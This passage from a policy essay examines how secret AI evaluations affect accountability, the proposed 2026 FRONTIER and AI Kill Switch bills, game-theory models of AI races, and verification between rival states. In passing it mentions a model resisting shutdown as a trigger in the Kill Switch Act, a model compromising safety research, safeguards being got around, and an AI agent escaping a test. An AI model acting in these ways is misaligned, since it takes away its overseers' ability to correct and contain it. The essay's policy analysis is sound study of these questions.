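An inspector general works inside an agency and can usually read its classified records and interview its staff. The NSA's inspector general could check whether the director had applied the same threshold to every company, which no outsider can do. But inspectors general can only recommend changes, and the president can remove them. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone. The GAO works for Congress, so it is more independent of the president, but it has long had trouble getting full access to intelligence agencies.

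An NSA tester who thinks the benchmark is dangerously wrong can go to the inspector general and, through that office, to the intelligence committees. A 1998 law created this route for "urgent concerns", such as serious abuses and violations of the law. It excludes differences of opinion about policy, and a complaint that the threshold is too high could easily count as one. The tester can't legally take classified information to the press.

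Thomas Drake, an NSA executive, complained internally about a wasteful surveillance project and later talked to a newspaper reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. They dropped those charges the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, but by then his career at the agency was over.

A developer's employees have more options, since California's SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. If a system card contains a false statement, they can identify it and explain the error. But an employee with a clearance who knows the NSA's classified score couldn't lawfully include it in a report to the state.

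### Foreign governments and the press

A foreign government can test an American model sold in its country, and the European Commission can restrict one sold in the EU. Neither can do much about a model that the United States has kept off the market. The US government may share a classified finding with a close ally, but on condition that the ally keeps it secret. Axios lists allies among those who must guess how the administration will apply its framework.

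Reporters have no right to see a classified evaluation, although American courts very rarely stop them from publishing one they have obtained. Bloomberg published Lutnick's June letter, but when reporters don't have such documents, they depend on what officials choose to leak. They relied on such leaks for the claim that the NSA had verified Amazon's finding.

### When a developer publishes something misleading

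Far more people can hold a developer to account for a false public result:

- **Investors** can sue if a false statement affected the share price, though they generally have to prove that the company knew it was false or was reckless.
- **Regulators** can act against deceptive claims. SB 53 specifically forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.
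- **People harmed by a model** can use the system card in court to show that the developer knew about a danger or misdescribed it.
- **Researchers and rivals** can damage the company's reputation, as Simula may have done when it criticised the presentation of UK AISI's finding about Mythos 5.

An NSA team that got a score wrong would face few outside consequences. The government is largely immune from lawsuits over its policy judgements, and customers can't switch to a competing agency. Other officials might find and correct the mistake, but nobody outside the government would learn how often that happens.

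Vague statements are hard to prove false, which weakens public accountability in practice. For example, a court could hardly call Anthropic's description of Fable 5's cyber safeguards a lie, even though Amazon's researchers soon got around them. The threat of lawsuits may also encourage companies to publish less or to describe their results even more vaguely.

### The bills of 2026

Two House bills with sponsors from both parties would create specific powers to restrict a model, and some way to contest their use. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced one of them on July 23, according to Representative Lieu's office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The other, the FRONTIER Act, went to committee the same day. Representative Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act*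 (2026) give these terms:

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can restrict a model | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Grounds | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | An incident that has already occurred, such as a model resisting shutdown or causing ten deaths |
| Duration | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding | No fixed limit |
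| Objections | A fast hearing at which the secretary must justify the order, then the federal courts in Washington | A petition within 48 hours, which fails if the secretary doesn't answer in five days; an appeals court can also review the order |
| Reports to Congress | Every order, and a summary twice a year | A report on each order |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

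The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have changed the argument over Fable 5. For cyber weapons, it counts a model's help as a catastrophic risk only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". Anthropic's evidence that other models could do the same work would therefore have been central, and Lutnick would have had to answer it at a hearing. The act also lets an order cover only particular uses or users, so officials could have blocked help with hacking without cutting off every foreigner.

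The Kill Switch Act would not have helped in June because it does not provide for halting a release over a worrying evaluation. It allows a model to be shut down only after an incident, and it excludes anything that happens during red-teaming or other structured tests.

The FRONTIER Act would also require developers with the largest revenues and AI spending to hire licensed assessors, who would report at least every six months. The developers would have to publish those reports with redactions. If a state or federal attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, a Commerce Department official could read the full report in private and would have to rule within 30 days. This resembles a judge's private review, but the official would belong to the department that can halt the model. The public couldn't obtain the full reports under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Kill Switch Act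 has a similar exemption for companies' filings.

The FRONTIER Act would be the only law federal officials could use to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but they might get around this by using export controls and giving a different reason. In its summary, Trahan's office doesn't explain how a company could respond to classified evidence at a hearing.

Neither bill is known to have come close to passing. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee on September 9, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, had been pushing for a committee vote that month and, after the Hugging Face break-in, wanted to add rules on containing models. None of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor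 by September 17, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

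## Secrecy and the race between developers

A developer deciding how long to test a model has to guess what its rivals will do in the meantime. Published evaluations help it estimate how far ahead or behind it is, which is harder when evaluations are secret. In the best-known formal model of an AI race, the race is less dangerous when developers don't know their rivals' positions.

### Two teams and one prize

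Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has four parts:

- *Capability* is how good a team is at building AI. Each team gets a random value between zero and some maximum, and every value is equally likely.
- *Safety* is how many precautions a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- *Enmity* is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.
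- The *winning rule* is that the team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

In a race between two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1 and full enmity, a team gains only if it wins and its project succeeds. Its expected payoff is therefore its chance of winning multiplied by its safety.

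Suppose neither team knows any capability, even its own. Both face the same choice, so they pick the same safety and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. The extra wins add about 0.01 times its safety to its expected payoff. But the half of races it would have won anyway also become slightly riskier, which lowers that payoff by about 0.01 times 1/2. Cutting therefore helps the team whenever safety is above 1/2, so both teams stop at 1/2, and the probability of disaster is also 1/2.

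Now suppose both teams know both capabilities. The leader then sets its safety equal to its lead, because the other team would need a safety below zero to win. If the leader chose any more safety, the other team could win with its own safety still above zero. The gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/3, so the probability of disaster is 2/3.

The paper's general formulas give the same two figures. They also give 2/3 when each team knows only its own capability, which is closer to the position of a company that tests its own models. (In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues considered complete ignorance fairly realistic because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build.) In this example, the extra danger comes from a team learning its own capability, and also learning its rival's adds nothing on average.

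The risk in individual races can differ greatly from the average. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety of 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If it learns that its rival is at 0.7, it cuts its safety to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. If it learns that its rival is at 0.2, it raises its safety to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%.

Changing the assumptions can also make publication clearly better or clearly worse. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

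| Two teams | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, capability from 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Half enmity, capability from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Full enmity, capability from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

With half enmity, the trailing team has less reason to gamble, so a leader that can see its lead is safer. In the last row, capability matters more than cutting corners. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, which is rarely true of the winner. If both capabilities are public, even a very strong leader takes risks when its rival is close.

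These results don't settle whether officials should publish evaluations, because the model covers only what teams know about capability. It assumes that every team already knows how likely disaster is at each level of safety. A real evaluation can reveal that an AI model is more dangerous than its developer thought, as Anthropic discovered when OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led it to check its own tests. The theoretical model also doesn't allow teams to make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

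### Misjudging a rival

Under the winning rule, the stronger side always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed this rule in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* by giving the weaker side some chance of winning. A small lead helps more when the race has a higher "decisiveness", as they call it. With a lead of 0.1, a state would win about 55% of the time at a decisiveness of 2, 65% at 6 and 88% at 20.

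Researchers found that publishing capabilities has two opposite effects. Rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, but those who learn they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is larger when luck matters a lot, because cutting corners then gains a close rival little. In a simulation with high enmity between rivals, publication was safer than secrecy until decisiveness, which rises as luck matters less, reached about 6. Above that, publication was more dangerous.

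It's hard to say how much a small lead matters in AI. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so publishing evaluation results would often reveal a close race. But several of these companies have prospered while taking turns in the lead, which suggests that a small lead doesn't matter much. That could change if the first company to automate AI research gained a lead that no other company could overcome.

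Cold War history contains examples of both effects. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting about production. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4 to its own 40 or so. In the opposite case, President Eisenhower underestimated the Soviet satellite programme and gave his own little urgency, until the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 started a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases aren't evidence of which effect is more common.

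AI companies can buy access to one another's products and test them, so they are more likely to misjudge unreleased models, which are also the ones the government tests in secret. Published government results could correct some errors about foreign rivals. For example, CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind suggests that an American company could spend some time on safety without losing its lead to DeepSeek, though the finding is less reassuring about the company's American competitors.

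A published ranking might also alarm developers who are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but added to a player's risk. Players chose it more often when they had fallen behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, and a player in a laboratory has much less at stake than a company. Still, the patterns give some reason to doubt that a trailing developer would calmly give up.

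Publishing algorithms is riskier than publishing scores. Bostrom (2017), who also worked on the 2013 model, argues that sharing algorithms or source code would narrow the gap in actual ability between developers. Suppose a nearly finished system needs six more months of work to be controllable. A developer with a one-year lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a one-month lead can't. Bostrom is more favourable to openness about safety measures and goals. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on an online forum, similarly recommends keeping capabilities private while sharing methods for making AI behave as intended.

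A report on a model's safeguards has to give some idea of what the model could do without them, because readers otherwise can't tell whether the safeguards are good enough. But an evaluation score helps a rival developer much less than source code would, because the rival still has to work out how to achieve the same score.

### When a warning advertises progress

A company that warns the public about a dangerous ability also reveals that it has built a model with that ability. Ding (2026) models this problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. In the paper, a laboratory finds solid evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish it. Publication lets defenders prepare, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up.

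Advanced laboratories have the most to lose if rivals speed up to catch them, so they withhold dangerous findings more often. In one of Ding's numerical examples, 18% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28% of the others. Such a warning makes the rival speed up 61% of the time. Warnings still reduce the risk of an accident slightly, because the defenders' preparations lower the risk more than the rival's haste raises it.

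Rewarding companies for publishing can undo this result. If the reward is large enough, more laboratories issue warnings, but the rival speeds up after each one and the overall risk rises. Ding shows that voluntary warnings are sure to reduce risk only if the laboratory's sole benefit is a lower chance of a shared accident. A laboratory may also benefit from publicity. Sam Altman described Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview as "fear-based marketing", and a cynical reader could say the same of any company's warning.

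In Ding's model, adding a confidential channel to defenders alongside public warnings lowers the chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up from 61% to about 8%, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold. If the rival sped up after public warnings as often as before, advanced laboratories would all report confidentially instead. The remaining public warnings would come from less advanced laboratories, which aren't worth speeding up to catch.

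This is good theoretical support for confidential reporting, but not for classification in particular. Reports only need to be kept from rivals, and they must reach people who can fix the problem. A classified result that stays inside the NSA might reach too few of those people. Ding's figures are also invented for illustration, so the direction of the changes matters more than their size.

There is little evidence that warnings speed up rivals. Shortly after the Mythos Preview announcement, OpenAI expanded its programme for giving trusted users cyber tools, but the programme had been running since February. Ding says public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

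A better example of a quick reaction comes from mathematics. According to Ding, OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Redirecting a team to a mathematics problem is much easier than bringing forward a frontier model. But the case suggests that a rumour can be enough to prompt a rival effort, so keeping a result secret may not prevent one.

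### Slowing down together

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but doubted that anyone could enforce it. By September, Amodei was publicly calling for a slower pace, with support from Hassabis, Altman and Elon Musk. Each company would still have to believe that the others were slowing down.

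*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines two firms whose research could cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes far past the point where stopping makes sense. If they find out too slowly, the first firm to stop may fall far behind before its rival reacts. Each firm can then keep racing because it expects the other to, and if both race forever, disaster is certain.

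Greater transparency doesn't always help at first. When firms only partly trust each other, getting news sooner means a firm loses less by waiting to see whether its rival stops, so each may wait for the other to go first. If news travels faster still, this problem goes away, because a firm that stops can expect its rival to follow almost at once.

Fudenberg and Koh's later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), is closer to the current dispute because it deals with hidden progress inside companies. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and two firms can agree, in effect, to keep pace with it. But each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, when a new model comes out. If safety advances at half the speed of an all-out race, a firm that can hide its work for six months can gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. With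 a one-month delay, the lead is only about two weeks.

Shortening the delay helps when the risk is moderate. If the risk is very low, neither firm will hold back no matter how much it can see, and if it is very high, holding back is worthwhile even with a long delay. Transparency makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because racing remains a stable outcome as long as each firm expects the other to race.

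A secret government test does not shorten this delay, because the rival never sees the result. A system card published on launch day shortens it only slightly, because the company may already have been using the model for months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators such as METR inside companies to reveal progress before release. These evaluators could perhaps confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed pace without publishing how it trained its models.

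The formal models disagree less than they first appear to, because they start from different conditions:

| Model | When disclosure helps | When it harms or makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Enmity is moderate and cutting corners can win the race | Enmity is high and capability matters more than cutting corners |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Luck plays a large part | Small leads decide the race |
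| Ding | The laboratory gains only from a lower accident risk | Large outside rewards draw out warnings that rivals chase |
| Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026 | News of a stop travels fast enough for the rival to follow | Trust is middling and somewhat faster news tempts each firm to wait |
| Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026 | Moderate risk makes restraint worthwhile if firms can check on each other | Risk is so low or so high that hidden progress doesn't change the outcome |

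Governments can sometimes arrange a mutual slowdown without publishing anything. For example, the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. The agency had heard from both companies and could ask the same thing of each. This could work well with two or three American developers that trust the agency, though they would still have to take its word about what their rivals were doing. A Chinese developer would have no reason to trust the NSA's account of its rivals' work.

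Public announcements have a related weakness. Competitors learned from Anthropic's training delay in November that one company was holding back, but the announcement gave them no test for deciding when to do the same. A published standard with an agreed measure would be more useful than a secret request or an unexplained pause.

### Advantages for the largest firms

Hidden criteria favour the companies that have seen them, because they can run similar tests early and plan for a delay. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House previewed the August framework with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition that asked for the framework to be published argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories.

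Open-source developers have particular reason to complain, because they can't recall published weights and so have a greater need to know the rules before launch. They also need to know whether giving partners early access to an open model is practical, given the risk of leaks.

The immediate harm may be small. By Forlini's account, several smaller companies attended the August briefing, and few small developers can afford to build a model that would be covered. But the threshold could change without notice, and investors might hesitate to fund a company that can't tell them whether its next model would need a review.

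There is also an uncomfortable argument that discouraging some competitors would make the race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with full enmity and capabilities from 0 to 1, the risk of disaster when everyone knows everything rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

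That argument gives little support to hidden criteria. The firms that attended the briefing include most of the leading American competitors, so keeping out a small company would hardly reduce the number of leading firms. A government that wanted fewer competitors could also say so and defend the policy in public. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics of government intervention who worry that it would mainly protect large firms' profits.

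Early access raises a similar problem because it gives partners something valuable. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of model releases, argues that once attackers can use AI to turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack almost immediately, defenders' only head start comes from having the newest model while attackers have an older one. AI Frontiers calls the time before public release an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use a new model to find and repair flaws.

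The same head start can be a commercial advantage. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the public could use Fable 5, while OpenAI's had GPT-5.6 for 13 days. A model that is good at finding software flaws is usually good at writing software too, so a partner could build products with it while competitors waited. Limiting partners to defensive work would reduce this advantage. There is no public evidence that any partner used its access to overtake a rival, but such evidence would be hard to find because the list of partners is secret.

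### Sharing models with foreign testing institutes

A foreign government's testers can provide a second opinion from outside the system that approved a model. For example, UK AISI's finding about how often Mythos 5 compromised safety research complicated the developer's account.

The June export controls show how easily such testing could stop. UK AISI's staff had tested Mythos 5 before launch, but as foreign nationals they would presumably have needed a licence to test the repaired version while the controls were in force. Among government testers, only those working for the government that imposed the controls would have been sure of access.

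American officials could reasonably worry about sharing unreleased models more widely. Every additional copy or login is another target for thieves, and an ally's intelligence agency might want to use the model for its own hacking. Remote access would reduce the danger of theft but not of misuse. The developer could also limit the institute's tests to the questions another government most needs answered.

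Sharing results is easier than sharing models. CAISI and UK AISI's joint work on Kimi K3 shows that two governments can agree on tests and publish the scores. They could do the same for an American model, as they did in 2024, if its developer agreed. If the US government classified the result, UK AISI's findings would no longer be an independent public check.

### Verification between rival states

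This problem is harder for rivals, because each side suspects that the other's inspectors are spies. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that an agreement needs enough monitoring to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Sometimes no amount of monitoring meets both conditions.

Suppose two countries agree not to train models above a certain level. Secret training would benefit one of them by 30 units, and getting caught would harm it by 100. It will cheat unless the chance of being caught is at least 30%. Satellites and spies would catch it 20% of the time, so the agreement fails without inspections. Inspectors would raise the chance to 60%, but they might also learn how to sabotage the country's data centres or steal its models. If the harm from that exposure outweighs the benefit of the agreement, the country will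 keep the inspectors out even if it never meant to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several disputes. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This made Iraq appear to be hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the most successful limits covered large warships, which each country could count by spying. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory.

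AI evaluations are awkward to inspect because a model's hacking ability can itself be a weapon. If the United States showed China the NSA's tasks, it might reveal flaws that American agencies exploit, and a full set of results would show what an American model could break into. Ordinary public benchmarks would reveal much less. The American assessments of Chinese open-weight models resemble the earlier practice of counting warships, since anyone can download the weights and test them. But these assessments can't establish the abilities of stronger models that a Chinese company keeps to itself.

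New technology won't necessarily let countries verify an agreement without exposing their secrets. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that tools such as small satellites and AI can make an agreement easier to check but also make espionage more effective. A device that only counted active chips would be safer for the inspected country than one that recorded what the chips were computing, but it would be worse at distinguishing a forbidden training run from ordinary use.

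War on the Rocks, a national security publication, has published another warning about applying lessons from arms control to AI. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. A country that believes winning the AI race would give it a lasting monopoly may have no comparable reason to accept parity.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* that secrecy is dangerous even for the country or company that is ahead. Only a small group would be looking for signs that the AI had aims its developers didn't intend, and its members would be under pressure to win. Outside scientists who might have noticed a mistake wouldn't know the system existed. The small group could also use the AI to gain enormous power before anyone could object.

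The main objection to openness is that it would help China catch up. This is a strong argument against publishing weights or training methods, but a weaker one against announcing what a system can do and why its developer thinks it is safe. Kokotajlo and Dean Ball proposed roughly this kind of disclosure in 2024. Even announcing what a system can do could make a rival hurry, as in Ding's model, so the case for doing it depends on outside scientists finding problems that insiders would have missed.

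*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to make governments and companies more secretive, and to make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Each side would then know less about the other's precautions and have more reason to assume the worst.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

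An incident channel between the two governments is a sensible place to begin, because a warning that an AI agent has escaped from a test can be useful without revealing how the agent was built. It also lets officials explain that an intrusion was an accident before the other side treats it as an attack. But neither government can report an incident that its own companies have hidden from it, and either might withhold one that would reveal an unreleased model's abilities.
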